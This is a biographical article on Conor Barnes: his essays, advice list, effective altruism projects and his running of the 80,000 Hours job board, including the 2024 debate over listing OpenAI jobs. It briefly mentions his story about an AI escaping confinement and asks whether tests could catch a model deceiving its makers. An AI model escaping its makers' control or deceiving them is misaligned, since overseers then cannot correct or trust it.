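# Conor Barnes: from writing as Ideopunk to running the 80,000 Hours job board

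## From radical politics to rationalist blogging, 2018 to 2020

Conor Barnes is a Canadian writer and software engineer who runs the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. The board lists selected vacancies. His title on the organization's *Meet the team* page is Job Board Product Engineer. He joined as a software engineer after working at a startup and as a library cataloguer. He has also written essays, advice and fiction, some of it under the pen name Ideopunk.

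Most of that writing belongs to two overlapping communities. Rationalists try to reason and decide better, and they gather largely around LessWrong, a site where members post essays and vote on one another's work. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and its main discussion site is the EA Forum. 80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism and is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. It describes its mission as helping people use their careers to solve the world's most pressing problems, and it now concentrates on careers that could help advanced AI go well.

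Ideopunk is Barnes. The EA Forum account registered as "ideopunk" displays his name, and its comments page, *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*, includes a comment he wrote as manager of the 80,000 Hours job board. On a second profile, Barnes lists his job as software engineer at 80,000 Hours and links to one of his stories on the Ideopunk Twitter account. The origin of the name is not in the public record.

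The earliest text in this history is less certainly his. On 11 December 2018 the online magazine Quillette published "Sad Radicals", an essay by a Conor Barnes whom it describes as a writer, poet and web developer. The *Barnes, Conor* page on the short-fiction site Literally Stories describes a Canadian writer living in Halifax with poems in *Modern Haiku* and *Frogpond*. Halifax is also where the Barnes of 80,000 Hours took part in effective altruism. The name, trade and literary interests all fit, so one person probably wrote everything discussed here. But no author note links the essay to Ideopunk or 80,000 Hours, so what it says about its author's life may not apply to the Barnes of 80,000 Hours.

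### The case against radical communities

Barnes's Quillette essay *Sad Radicals* is part memoir and part theory. He became an anarchist at 18, moved in with other anarchists, worked at a vegetarian co-op cafe, and protested against tuition fees, prison privatisation and pipelines. Later he fell out with the group and then with its ideas. He defines a radical community as one whose members are all completely dissatisfied with existing society, see it as oppressive, and want to alter or destroy it because they believe it cannot redeem itself by its own means. This definition excludes most people on the left, such as a campaigner who expects parliament to lower tuition fees.

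Barnes sets his argument against a book from inside the movement, *Joyful Militancy* (2017) by Nicholas Montgomery and Carla Bergman. Montgomery and Bergman are radicals who dislike the movement's public denunciations and constant policing of who counts as a proper member. Barnes reads them as treating this toxicity as coming from outside radicalism, whereas he thinks radicalism itself generates it. Radicals could keep their beliefs and learn to treat each other better if the toxicity came from outside, but gentler manners will do little if the beliefs produce it.

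His main explanation is what he calls the "paradigm of suspicion". The philosopher Paul Ricœur had grouped Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as a "school of suspicion", thinkers who looked for repressed meaning beneath the surface of texts and societies. Barnes thinks today's radicals inherited this habit through Michel Foucault and others, and applied it to daily life. With enough effort, anyone can read hidden privilege or domination into any remark, so the search never ends. Barnes quotes the anarchist professor Richard Day, who recommends "infinite responsibility", which means never thinking one has identified all the oppression in the world or in oneself. To Barnes this amounts to infinite guilt, "a kind of Christianity without salvation". Nobody can establish their own good standing for long, so the best defence is to attack someone else's, which is how Barnes explains the cliques and status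 games among people who say they oppose every hierarchy.

Every worldview eventually runs into facts that do not fit it, and its holders can either adapt it or treat the facts as a threat. Barnes reserves the word "ideology" for a worldview whose adherents treat all conflicting knowledge as a threat, so that they become guardians of the truth and stop seeking it. Isolation makes this easier. His non-anarchist friends fell away, and the disagreements left inside the group were about strategy or fine points, such as whether polyamory is queer or privileged. Theories that outsiders never test have to become more convoluted to keep explaining the world.

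This definition describes how people handle evidence, so it can apply to a liberal or a libertarian as well as a radical. To explain why radical beliefs in particular push people towards being ideologues, Barnes points to what he calls "kafkatrapping", which means treating opposition to a view as proof of it. Anyone who argues this way will say that a member of a minority who disagrees has internalised oppression, and that a privileged person who disagrees has shown their guilt, so no dissenter can supply counter-evidence. The essay gives no way to tell how many radicals argue like this.

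The part on exploitation, which argues from incentives, is more convincing. Barnes writes that radical groups attract compassionate people and people who have been hurt, who in turn attract people who prey on them. The only requirement for entry is the ability to rail against capitalism in the right vocabulary. He then looks at the "accountability process", in which a survivor of abuse makes demands of the perpetrator and the community enforces them. Radicals prefer it to the police because they do not want to hand comrades to the prison system. They also hold that one should believe people who say they are victims. Barnes accepts that norm within families and close friendships, where people know each other and answer for what they say. In a loose crowd, he argues, abusers can exploit it, because an accusation counts as true once someone makes it and no neutral party examines it. He says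 his own break began when someone told him that her friends might beat him up unless he admitted to being a white supremacist, and that he should pay her for her emotional labour.

Any group with open entry, automatic belief and no outside adjudicator would run the same risk, whether or not it drew on Foucault or anarchist doctrine. That makes the point more persuasive and less specific to radicalism.

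Barnes advises disillusioned radicals to leave radical politics and put the same energy into gradual improvement. He draws on the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that political struggle takes a great deal of time, burdens opponents, and often ends in a harmful or unjust policy, so effort is better spent on aims one knows to be good. Barnes's own examples include choosing conversation over confrontation and soup kitchens over vandalism. Drawing on Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he also argues that infant mortality and extreme poverty have fallen sharply, and that nobody in the West still defends wife-beating or denying women the vote. He grants that liberal societies have not ended oppression, but he thinks no other kind of society has made real progress against it.

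The vote is an awkward example for him because some of the British women who campaigned for it smashed windows and set fires, and historians still dispute whether that helped or delayed them. Liberal societies have made progress, but this does not show that patience alone produced it.

The essay relies on Barnes's experience of one scene and on other witnesses, among them Trent Eady, who left a similar milieu in Montreal, and a contributor to the zine *the Broken Teapot* who had watched manipulators adopt the language of accountability. All of them wrote because something had gone wrong. The essay doesn't include people who lived happily in a housing co-op for years, or compare radical groups with churches, sports clubs or startups, which also have abusers and cliques. It makes it credible that these mechanisms exist, but it cannot show how common they are or that radical groups suffer from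 them more than others do. The essay reached a large audience, and Tucker Carlson interviewed Barnes on television that month, as Legal Insurrection's *Former Anarchist Describes Life Inside the Far Left as Cult-Like and Sad* recounts.

### A list of advice

Ideopunk's next widely read piece, *100 Tips for a Better Life*, came two years later and was very different from the first. He copied it from his blog to LessWrong on 22 December 2020. He credited the idea to "Jacobian", the online name of Jacob Falkovich, whose blog Putanumonit had carried a similar list in 2019.

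Falkovich's list began as a game on Twitter. Another user had challenged followers to produce at least 100 tweets on one topic, and Falkovich, who said he was no expert on anything in particular, tried to write 100 pieces of life advice in a day. Tens of thousands of people viewed the thread, and he expanded it into a blog post of 109 items. Barnes also turned a thread into a post, but his tone was milder. He recommends a second monitor and opening the window after cooking, while Falkovich's advice includes taking part in exactly one riot and taking MDMA once a year.

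Barnes's hundred items fall under twelve headings, from "Possessions" and "Cooking" to "Compassion" and "Joy". Most run to one to three sentences and give little or no evidence. The eight under "Rationality" are closest to LessWrong's usual concerns. One asks the reader to imagine a time-traveller from 2030 who reports that their plan failed, to guess which part broke, and to fix that part now. Another is for people who look up their symptoms online and find a terrible disease: check the base rate, meaning how common the disease is to begin with, and apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a symptom appears in 90% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. Then

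P(disease | symptom) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009.

Someone with the symptom has just under a 1% chance of having the disease, because about a hundred healthy people have the symptom for every sick person who does.

An obvious weakness of advice to strangers is that the writer does not know who is reading. Falkovich had warned that such advice is not meant to be followed to the letter and may need reversing. Barnes makes the same point twice, writing in tip 31 that the best advice comes from someone who knows you well, and in tip 41 that selfish people should hear advice to be more selfless and selfless people the opposite. Jason Kottke, who runs a long-standing link blog, quoted tip 31 in *Tips for a Better Life* but remained wary. He wrote that lists like this tend to address people whose lives are already fairly good, and that it is easy to imagine a list of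 the opposite tips working too. He then picked out about a dozen tips that had struck him.

The list spread well beyond the site. Kottke named Conor Barnes as its author, and so does the bibliographer Pablo Stafforini, who lists it as Barnes (2020), *100 tips for a better life*. The Nonlinear Library, which uses text-to-speech to record what it considers the best rationalist and EA writing, released an audio version of Ideopunk's *100 Tips for a Better Life*. On LessWrong, one reader made a flashcard deck of the tips and another reported rereading the compassion section every week for months, while others thought a hundred tips were too many.

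Readers there also argued with individual items. Tip 25 begins with the claim that history remembers those who got to market first. Several people replied that it usually does not, because later entrants can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and hardly anyone can name the search engines before Google or the social networks before Facebook. The objection is right about the history, but it does less to undermine the rest of the tip, which is that releasing something matters more than perfecting it.

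Tip 60, written in capital letters, is not to talk to cops. It comes with a note that this is not legal advice and a link to a 45-minute lecture on the American right to refuse to answer police questions. One reader found the summary much too broad, since most people he knew had dealt with the police only to report a stolen bike or a break-in. Another replied that when he reported a minor car accident that was clearly the other driver's fault, he got no compensation and his insurance premium went up. A third pointed out that an innocent mistake can look like a lie and land a person in jail. These readers were mostly discussing different situations, since silence may well be wise for a suspect under questioning but is little use to someone reporting a stolen bike.

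In tip 59, Barnes calls people grifters if they make you anxious and promise that they have the solution. A reader objected that climate scientists and public health officials during the Covid pandemic would both count as grifters by this definition. So would 80,000 Hours, which warns of catastrophe from AI and lists jobs aimed at preventing it.

### How much of the essay survives in the list

Barnes does not mention anarchism or the essay in the list, so any continuity is a matter of interpretation. Three tips resemble the essay's conclusions without the arguments for them. In tip 47, he warns that defining yourself by your suffering is a way to keep suffering forever. The essay similarly describes radicals who find meaning in pain by blaming it on the force they oppose, and who end up as permanent victims. In tip 84, he advises readers to resist joining in when a group turns on somebody,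 which applies to bystanders at a "call-out". In tip 57, he says two red flags, being perpetually aggrieved and being angry, identify almost all dangerous people. The essay also warns of abusers who exploit claims of harm.

Tip 57 also conflicts with Barnes's criticism, in the essay, of radicals for shutting out whoever disturbed them, because a rule to avoid aggrieved people shuts out those with a real grievance. Other tips soften the rule. In tip 88, for example, Barnes reminds readers that many people suffer invisibly and cannot make others understand their pain.

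Barnes's advice on politics is less clearly linked to his past. In tip 92 he tells readers that they have vanishingly little political influence, that their thoughts about politics will probably come to nothing, and that they might build things instead. A former activist could easily arrive at that view, but Falkovich, who showed no sign of an activist past, had already advised readers to ration political news and to repeat in the shower that their opinions on guns, taxes and immigration have no impact on the world. The tip may owe as much to Falkovich as to Barnes's own history. It is also more pessimistic than the essay, in which Barnes still hoped to redirect the devotion of former radicals into improving liberal society. One LessWrong reader replied that staying out of politics is itself a way of taking part in it.

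In tip 100, Barnes returns to the argument from progress. He writes that bad things happen dramatically, like a pandemic, while good things happen gradually, like the yearly fall in malaria deaths, so people who follow the news get too dismal a picture. Kottke objected that harm also builds up slowly. Lung cancer follows forty years of cigarettes, and experts had warned of a pandemic like Covid for years before it came. Kottke is right that harm is not always sudden. His examples don't refute the narrower claim that slow improvements get less attention than they deserve, but they suggest that slow dangers are just as easy to miss.

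## Effective altruism, risk forecasts and fiction about AI, 2015 to 2023

Buonanno and Lizka (2022), in *Who wants to be hired?*, invited members of the EA Forum to advertise themselves in a fixed format. Barnes, who had been around effective altruism for seven years, posted his profile as Ideopunk on 29 May 2022. He lived in Halifax, would work remotely but not move, and wanted a full-time job as a web developer or software engineer. His skills included JavaScript, React, Go and Rust, and he offered "100 Tips for a Better Life" as a writing sample. He called himself "cause neutral", meaning he was open to working on any of the movement's problems, from malaria to AI.

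Barnes wrote that he had followed effective altruism since 2015. If he also wrote the Quillette essay, he knew the movement three years before he advised disillusioned radicals to put their energy into gradual improvement. In 2019 he took the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income throughout one's working life to the organizations one thinks will do the most good. The orange diamond beside his name on the forum marks the pledge. In a later comment he wrote that it was "astounding" to think that he had taken the pledge and, "assuming the numbers add up", had saved a life.

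The next item in his profile is "1Day Sooner (pre-)volunteer 2020". The group 1Day Sooner formed that year to promote trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers with Covid to test vaccines faster. The "pre-" suggests that Barnes had signed up as willing to join a trial, and he did not claim to have taken part in one. The last items are an EA novella from 2021 and a "nascent" group for effective altruists and rationalists in Halifax.

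Barnes got into software engineering without a degree, as he mentioned years later to a forum user who wanted career advice. He hesitated to recommend the field as the safe, well-paid career it used to be, but still thought learning to code was a quick way to pick up useful skills.

In December 2022 Buonanno reported hearing back from 46 of the people who had posted in the thread. Four had found work through it, including one who got a three-month contract and one who would probably have got the job anyway. Ten had found EA jobs by other means. The public record does not show whether the thread had anything to do with Barnes's later job at 80,000 Hours.

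Barnes's comments on the movement are loyal, and his one firm reservation is about "totalizing" organizations. When another member, Peter Berggren, wrote semi-seriously about them, Barnes urged readers not to join one, because such communities often harm their members and make it hard to reason well. He made much the same complaint about anarchists in the Quillette essay. But he defended employers who expect applicants to share their values. He had just helped a friend with a résumé for an organization that wanted staff to care about its feminist mission, and he thought shared values improved decisions and kept an organization from drifting. A forum user called Arepo replied that plenty of common hiring practices are bad, and asked how much agreement was enough. Barnes had specified "overarching" values, which leaves room for argument about everything else, but an employer that hires only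 people who share its beliefs will have fewer staff who notice when those beliefs are wrong.

Elsewhere on the forum he discussed the idea that people "graduate" from philosophies. He suggested that people may outgrow libertarianism or socialism once they see that society is too messy for a simple political theory. He thought effective altruism was more robust because the suffering and existential risks it addresses remain, as do opportunities to do something about them. One reader objected to his calling socialism arguably "adolescent", citing figures that 59% of political philosophers favour it and 27% favour capitalism. A poll of philosophers makes it hard to treat socialism as a view people hold only until they have thought about it, though it cannot settle whether socialism is right.

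### A ranking of donors and a tree of catastrophes

Barnes worked on two websites in 2022, and both relied on quantifying things that most people leave vague. In a competition with a deadline of 7 March, the FTX Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, offered $5,000 for each new project idea it liked enough to publish. One of the proposals inspired Barnes and Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, to start the first website, which Barnes built while Sempere worked on the data.

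He revealed this in reply to a very similar plan. In *Proposal* (2022), Elliot Olds suggested a counterpart to the Forbes list of billionaires that would rank living people by how much good their donations had done. Researchers would weight each person's lifetime giving by the effectiveness of the recipients. Olds hoped that rich people would compete for places, and guessed that the list had a 0.1% to 1% chance of moving about $110 billion to effective causes over ten years.

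Donations to different causes are hard to put on one scale. One reader asked how to compare a billion dollars for malaria prevention with the same sum for AI safety research, or for a campaign to stop Chilean prawn farmers cutting off the animals' eyestalks. Whoever compiles the ranking must decide how to weigh prawns against children. Olds proposed letting visitors set their own weights, but recognised that a list everyone can rearrange may never become the one that billionaires care about. Olds and Barnes discussed working together on the chat service Discord. There is no public record of what became of the version Barnes was building with Sempere.

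Barnes did launch the other site, which he made with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a funder of work on risks to humanity's future. He presented it as an alternative to the Doomsday Clock, the dial that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets nearer to or further from midnight. He objected that a move from 100 seconds to 90 means the danger has grown but doesn't give a probability, and that a countdown implies midnight will eventually come. He also objected that the people who set the clock concentrate on nuclear war and climate change, while effective altruists tend to worry more about AI.

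Barnes drew a tree instead, with branches for the different futures humanity might face and a switch to pick out survival or extinction. He meant it for people, especially environmentalists, who fear a global catastrophe and feel unable to do anything about it. He wanted them to see that some of these futures could be prevented.

His probabilities came from Metaculus, a site that combines its members' forecasts into a community prediction. Its Ragnarök series covers large falls in the human population this century. Before Barnes visualized these forecasts, Besiroglu (2019), in *Ragnarök series*, had published results with a visualization tool that covered the likelihood and severity of each kind of catastrophe. Barnes made his version for the general public.

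Forecasters in the series first estimate the chance of a catastrophe before 2100, defined as the loss of at least 10% of the world's population. They then estimate the chance that a given cause is responsible if a catastrophe happens, and the chance that a catastrophe with that cause kills at least 95% of people. Multiplying the three gives the probability that the cause leads to a catastrophe before 2100 that kills at least 95% of people.

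Take the branch for "other" causes, those outside the named list. Suppose the chance of any catastrophe is 30%, a round number chosen for the example. An undated tally of the community's forecasts has "other" causes at 21%. For the last step, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021), the community prediction stood at 23.9%. Then

P(an "other" cause kills 95% or more) = 0.30 × 0.21 × 0.239 ≈ 0.015,

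or about 1.5%. The neighbouring branch, a catastrophe from the same causes that kills fewer than 95%, gets 0.30 × 0.21 × 0.761, or about 4.8%. Because one input is invented and the other two are undated, this illustrates the method and does not reproduce what visitors saw in 2022.

The same tally puts AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30%, biotechnology at 27%, "other" at 21%, natural pandemics at 11%, climate change at 6% and nanotechnology at 3%. These add up to 132% because forecasters answer each question separately and nothing makes their answers consistent. To draw the forecasts as a tree whose branches add up to 100%, one has to adjust them, for example by dividing each figure by 1.32, which cuts the 1.5% above to about 1.1%. The figures also only partly support Barnes's complaint about the Doomsday Clock. Forecasters rated climate change far below AI as a cause of mass death, but they put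 nuclear war close behind AI.

Readers on the forum found another weakness. The site's working title was the X-Risk Tree, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, but a 95% fall in population is neither extinction nor existential risk. Extinction can't be more likely than such a fall, because humanity cannot die out without first losing 95% of its members. Existential risk can be higher, because it includes futures where billions of people live on under a permanent tyranny. Barnes agreed that the name was "a little fudged".

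Barnes had a similar problem with the good outcomes. He wanted to separate a future in which humanity merely gets by, which he called "sustenance" or survival, from one in which it flourishes. The philosopher Toby Ord had given an estimate for flourishing, but Metaculus had no matching question in the series, so Barnes combined the two as "non-catastrophe". The green branches showed the probability that remained after subtracting the catastrophes. One visitor who clicked on a hopeful branch was startled to land on a forecast of civilization's decimation, because that was the only source to link to.

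Nobody has been able to check the tree's probabilities, although probabilities are easier to check than the Doomsday Clock's seconds to midnight. The "other" forecast on Metaculus had only 30 contributors, most of whom will have died by its scheduled resolution on 31 December 2124. Forecasters with a good record on elections or product launches may not be as accurate about events with so few precedents. The tree therefore showed the public more clearly what some forecasters believed, but gave little assurance that they were right.

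It is also unknown whether the site gave anyone hope. A commenter suggested interviewing some gloomy people to find out, and Barnes replied that he hadn't thought of that and called it a great idea. He quickly added other suggestions to the site, including a feature that let visitors enter their own predictions. He had offered $100 for a better name than his placeholder, "the tree of forking paths", a nod to Jorge Luis Borges. The winning entry was Possible Worlds Tree, a pun on Yggdrasil, the tree that holds up the worlds of Norse myth. Peter Hartree, another forum member, found it too long and preferred "Possibility Tree". Barnes later wrote that he had no capacity to improve the site and would not for a long time.

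### Meetups and stories

The Halifax group mentioned in his job profile became a monthly meetup. Barnes announced a kick-off for rationalists, effective altruists and readers of *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that is popular with both communities. Later sessions had themes, including "Moloch in the HRM". HRM stands for Halifax Regional Municipality, and Moloch is Alexander's name for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. Another session introduced effective altruism, and a later one was a discussion of AI safety.

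Meanwhile, Barnes was writing fiction. In an early comment on the forum, he supported a request for a private way to submit creative work, because editors elsewhere might treat a story posted there as already published. Aaron Gertler, who was running the call for entries, supplied a form. Barnes also has a Substack newsletter, Parhelia.

In the summer of 2022, Barnes argued that most existential risk scenarios are perfect material for entertaining stories, because they take place in the near future, involve human hubris, and allow for a hawk and a dove who disagree about what to do. He imagined a film like *Jurassic Park* or *The Day After Tomorrow*. He wrote that any one story is very unlikely to succeed and that success is mostly luck, though it helps to know publishers or directors. He therefore advised writers in the effective altruism (EA) movement to produce EA fiction alongside their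 other work and to look for those connections. He had just written a story in which an AI "escapes the box", the isolated system where its makers confine it, and had illustrated it with the AI image generator Midjourney.

This is a good argument that the stories could find an audience, but a weaker one that the audience would then do anything about the risk. The features that make the plots exciting may even mislead people, since a film needs a villain or a reckless scientist, while a real AI accident might come from ordinary people under commercial pressure.

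In a later list of goals for the year, Barnes planned to submit 12 short stories about transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society). He was also looking for a literary agent for a novel.

### Advice to a frightened reader

After joining 80,000 Hours, Barnes replied to a forum user who was distressed about AI and had collected some 30 conflicting diagnoses of what was coming. Barnes took the disagreement as a sign that everyone was deeply confused, which counts against confidence in doom as much as against confidence in safety. He suggested that the user start making their own guesses about specific questions, such as whether the law will require tests of new models, whether those tests will detect a model that deceives its makers, and whether AIs with very different goals would all seek power and resources as a means to those goals ("instrumental convergence").

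He had tried the method on another fear after Russia invaded Ukraine. He read as much as he could about the war, and it helped to ask which events would come before a nuclear strike. All of the news had worried him, but now he could sort it into probably bad and probably good developments. The Possible Worlds Tree likewise splits one large fear into smaller questions whose answers a person can estimate. Someone who works through the questions carefully may still conclude that the danger is greater than they had thought.

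Barnes also recommended working on the problem. He pointed out that AI safety organizations sometimes hire writers, and said he found his own work on the job board empowering although its effect on AI was "quite indirect". He admitted that being closer to the subject might make the stress worse. He also offered contrasting advice from C. S. Lewis, who told readers afraid of the atom bomb to live as they would have lived in the sixteenth century, when plague came to London almost every year. In a follow-up, Barnes told the user to stop spending all their free time on the question, set aside a fixed part of the day for it, and see friends who were good at distracting them.

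By then he was following the first half of his own advice by helping to fill jobs in AI safety, little more than a year after declaring himself neutral between causes. His projects in between show a growing interest in AI, but he had also built a site about donors and a tree in which AI was one of seven branches. None of the posts and comments described here explains this change, so it is unclear whether he joined 80,000 Hours because he was worried about AI or came to focus on AI because of the job.

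## Taking over the job board and the dispute over OpenAI listings, 2022 to 2024

In February 2022, three months before Barnes advertised himself for work on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours was looking for someone to lead its job board. The new head would manage the team and set the board's strategy and its policy on which jobs to list, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2022). More than 180,000 people had used the board in 2021, and over 100,000 received its weekly email. Readers clicked through to employers' advertisements more than 10,000 times a month, and the organization hoped to reach millions of users a year.

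Barnes almost certainly did not fill this vacancy. Applications closed on 27 February, the job was in London, and at the end of May he was still looking for work and unwilling to leave Halifax. Later that year the board had a new head, Kush, and was recruiting a full-stack developer to work with Kush. That job would have suited Barnes's skills, but there is no public record that he got it.

Barnes joined 80,000 Hours as a software engineer between 29 May 2022, when he posted in the hiring thread run by Buonanno and Lizka, and mid-2023, when he told the frightened forum reader that he worked on the job board. On 3 July 2024 he wrote "I run the 80,000 Hours job board", so he had taken over by then, probably within the previous year. On the forum he calls himself its manager. 80,000 Hours lists one other person with the board in his title, Rob Paine, a Job Board Associate.

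### How the board selects jobs

A vacancy can qualify for the job board by letting someone contribute directly to a problem that 80,000 Hours considers among the world's most pressing, or by helping them build career capital, meaning the skills, experience, connections and credentials to do more good later. Many jobs do both. As examples of career capital, Barnes mentioned learning about policy at a think tank and getting AI security experience at a cybersecurity organization.

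The team checks the vacancy pages of a list of organizations and takes suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. In a June 2026 version of the board's FAQ, 80,000 Hours wrote that the team normally spends less than a minute on each vacancy when the employer and type of role are familiar. It spends longer on unfamiliar vacancies and sometimes asks outside experts. 80,000 Hours advises readers to treat a listing as a positive signal, but not to count a job's absence against it, because the team misses many good jobs.

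The team also rates jobs, and visitors can sort by a score that combines the rating with the age of the listing:

score = 1000 × (rating + 1) / (working days since publication)^1.8

A job rated 9 that has been up for five working days scores about 552, while a job rated 1 that has been up for two scores about 574, so the newer job comes first despite its much lower rating. An alternative setting lowers the exponent from 1.8 to 1.1, which makes age matter less. The scores then become about 1,703 and 933, and the higher-rated job comes first.

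Readers have often mistaken the board for a list of high-impact jobs. Before Barnes took over, Yonatan Cale, a forum member, polled effective altruists on Twitter. Of 140 respondents, 55% had not known that some jobs were listed for career capital and thought this mattered. Barnes later told Cale that such jobs carry a "Career development" tag and that he saw little risk of misunderstanding. The tag helps when a job is listed only for career capital, but it helps less with safety jobs at AI companies, because people disagree about whether that work does any good.

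### A prompt engineer at Anthropic

Remmelt Ellen, another forum member, had emailed 80,000 Hours in May 2023 to object to its listings at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable AI models. Staff removed one job and referred him to their articles on working at AI companies. In February 2024 he made his complaint public, arguing that listed jobs in IT support, product management and prompt engineering helped the companies grow commercially and did nothing for safety. He also thought most visitors to the board knew little about the companies' records and would apply without being warned.

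Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on the subject, replied that a job at a leading AI company could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". Barnes then explained that the board had linked to Hilton's article from its descriptions of AI companies since the previous summer, but someone had accidentally removed the links a few weeks earlier while changing the database. Barnes's team had restored them. It had also taken down an Anthropic job for a "prompt engineer and librarian", who would work out and document good ways of instructing the company's models for its customers. Barnes wrote that the job was below the current bar for inclusion.

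Ellen thanked him for his openness and said he felt less as if he were "hitting a brick wall", but the underlying disagreement remained. By Hilton's reasoning, a job that involved no safety work could still qualify because of what the employee would learn, and an ambitious young engineer can learn a great deal at a fast-growing AI company. Any benefit to safety would come only after the engineer left or changed roles, while the company would get the engineer's work immediately.

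### The case for removing OpenAI

That spring OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team when Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned. The team had worked on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, responded at the start of July with *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). He argued that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it then had but delivered far less. OpenAI had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticize it or disclose the agreements, so outsiders could not take former employees' silence as a good sign. Arnold also cited Helen Toner, a former board member who accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading the board, and former employees who doubted that the company would handle very powerful AI safely.

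Arnold accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but he thought they would need an explicit plan, a firm sense of what safety work was for, and the ability to hold on to it under social pressure. A job board reaches people who have none of these, so he considered it the wrong way to recruit for such a company. He was less sure about Anthropic and did not mind 80,000 Hours publishing articles that weighed the arguments.

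Barnes replied the same day. He agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritize work on existential safety. After the previous month's news, he had cut the board's OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised.

His argument for the security jobs holds even if OpenAI is reckless. A company that cares nothing for humanity's future still doesn't want competitors to steal its models, and the world is safer if nobody steals them. An employee can do useful work there without trusting the company's motives. Arnold weakly disagreed but called the position reasonable and did not pursue the matter.

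The safety jobs were harder to defend. Barnes thought talented people could do important work in them even if they lacked influence and were a lower priority than the staff making the models more powerful. One reader, JackM, added that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for people who cared about safety to take them. Arnold answered that two waves of such people had already left, several because they had lost confidence in the company. He thought a typical new recruit would do slightly more harm than good, because OpenAI was good at getting capable people to do work that speeds up AI development.

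### Telling safety work from safetywashing

Arnold then asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI were safetywashing, or presenting work as AI safety when it does little to reduce the danger. His example was an OpenAI advertisement for a researcher in Alignment Science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI wanted someone to run experiments and write training code, but also someone keen to extend what language models could do. Arnold thought there was a 60% chance that the job was really to improve the models, with "token lip service to alignment".

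Barnes said he already left out some OpenAI jobs with safety-sounding titles because he doubted their focus. He was moving towards judging whole teams. He was happy to send people to the Alignment Science team, which said its task was to keep AI systems following human intent even when people can no longer supervise them directly, and to the Preparedness team, which was to track and prepare for catastrophic risks. He was less sure about Safety Systems, where safety work could blend into product work. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or rewrote its goals to give safety less weight.

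Barnes said the main disagreement was over whether to believe the team descriptions, which he did not expect to be "straightforward lies". Arnold thought OpenAI's broken promise on computing power had made its written statements nearly worthless as evidence. Arnold had also cited OpenAI's decision to allow military uses of its products, but withdrew that example after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had never promised to refuse military customers.

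Arnold's better point was that a team can mislead without lying. Its members may sincerely believe that work on today's models will teach them to control far more powerful ones, but overestimate how much they are learning. The team description would read the same either way. Barnes's publication test partly addresses this, because outsiders can judge published research and a team that publishes nothing will eventually fail the test. But the test takes a year, and the board may keep sending people to the team in the meantime. It also cannot show whether the research does enough good to outweigh any help it gives the company in building more dangerous systems.

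Elizabeth, a forum user, asked who would do good work at OpenAI but would never apply unless the board listed the job. She thought anyone suited to a safety job there had surely heard of the company, so the listing mainly reassured people who were hesitating. She made an exception for security jobs, since a security specialist might not think of OpenAI. Jeff Kaufman, who defended the board on most other points, conceded that he could not name anyone who needed the safety listings. He concluded that they did little good but also little harm. His conclusion about harm only follows if hesitant readers do not take a listing as encouragement.

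### Does a listing endorse the company?

Barnes had written that "we don't conceptualize the board as endorsing organisations", but many readers told him that visitors would take a listing as an endorsement. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in effective altruism, pointed out that 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good with their careers, and that it does in effect endorse many of the organizations it lists. He thought a short disclaimer could not undo that impression. He proposed splitting the board into one section for organizations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for any job that might do good. He would have changed his mind if a survey had found that fewer than 10% of visitors took a listing as an endorsement, but nobody in the discussion had such a survey. Ellen noted that a line at the top of the board described its jobs as "handpicked" for people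 who want to work on the world's biggest problems.

Kaufman saw no contradiction, because a harmful organization can still have a job in which the right person does a lot of good. A user called Rebecca replied that it is hard to judge the job separately from the organization. She argued that recommending a job implies the organization is run well enough for a new hire to do it, and OpenAI had not given its superalignment researchers the computing power they needed. She also doubted that such a job would build career capital, since a researcher without resources learns office politics instead. Her objection is a good one for research jobs at OpenAI, given how it had treated those researchers, but it is weaker for security jobs, because the company has its own interest in supporting that work.

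Habryka wanted the board to be blunter. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it cannot give a bad rating. He also recalled how much harm followed when people trusted the movement's good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. His draft description compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to make it less harmful. Cotton-Barratt preferred a more courteous tone but was also willing to use the tobacco comparison.

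### Three descriptions of OpenAI

Barnes acknowledged on 4 July that he had neglected the description of OpenAI beside its job listings. He had posted it while the news was breaking and had not revisited it since. He changed it the next day and again on 8 August.

| | Before 5 July 2024 | From 5 July | From 8 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is | a "leading" company | a "leading" company | a "frontier" company |
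| Its listed jobs | no comment | "We recommend specific positions" | "We post specific opportunities" |
| Its other jobs | no comment | not necessarily recommended | not necessarily recommended |
| Linked article covers | "considerations" | "considerations" | "concerns about doing harm" |
| OpenAI's conduct | "news stories relating to their safety work" | no comment | "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices" |

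In the July version, Barnes made clear that 80,000 Hours was not recommending every job at OpenAI, but dropped the only reference to the controversy. Arnold said this was better but still insufficient, and offered his own draft. Some of its wording, including "frontier" and "opportunities", appeared in the August version. Barnes did not adopt Arnold's suggestion that applicants should judge for themselves whether a job did more good than harm. He applied the phrase "concerns about doing harm" to Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well, and explained that he had kept the text short so that people would read it. Linda Linsefors, another forum member, had already looked for the July disclaimer and failed to find it.

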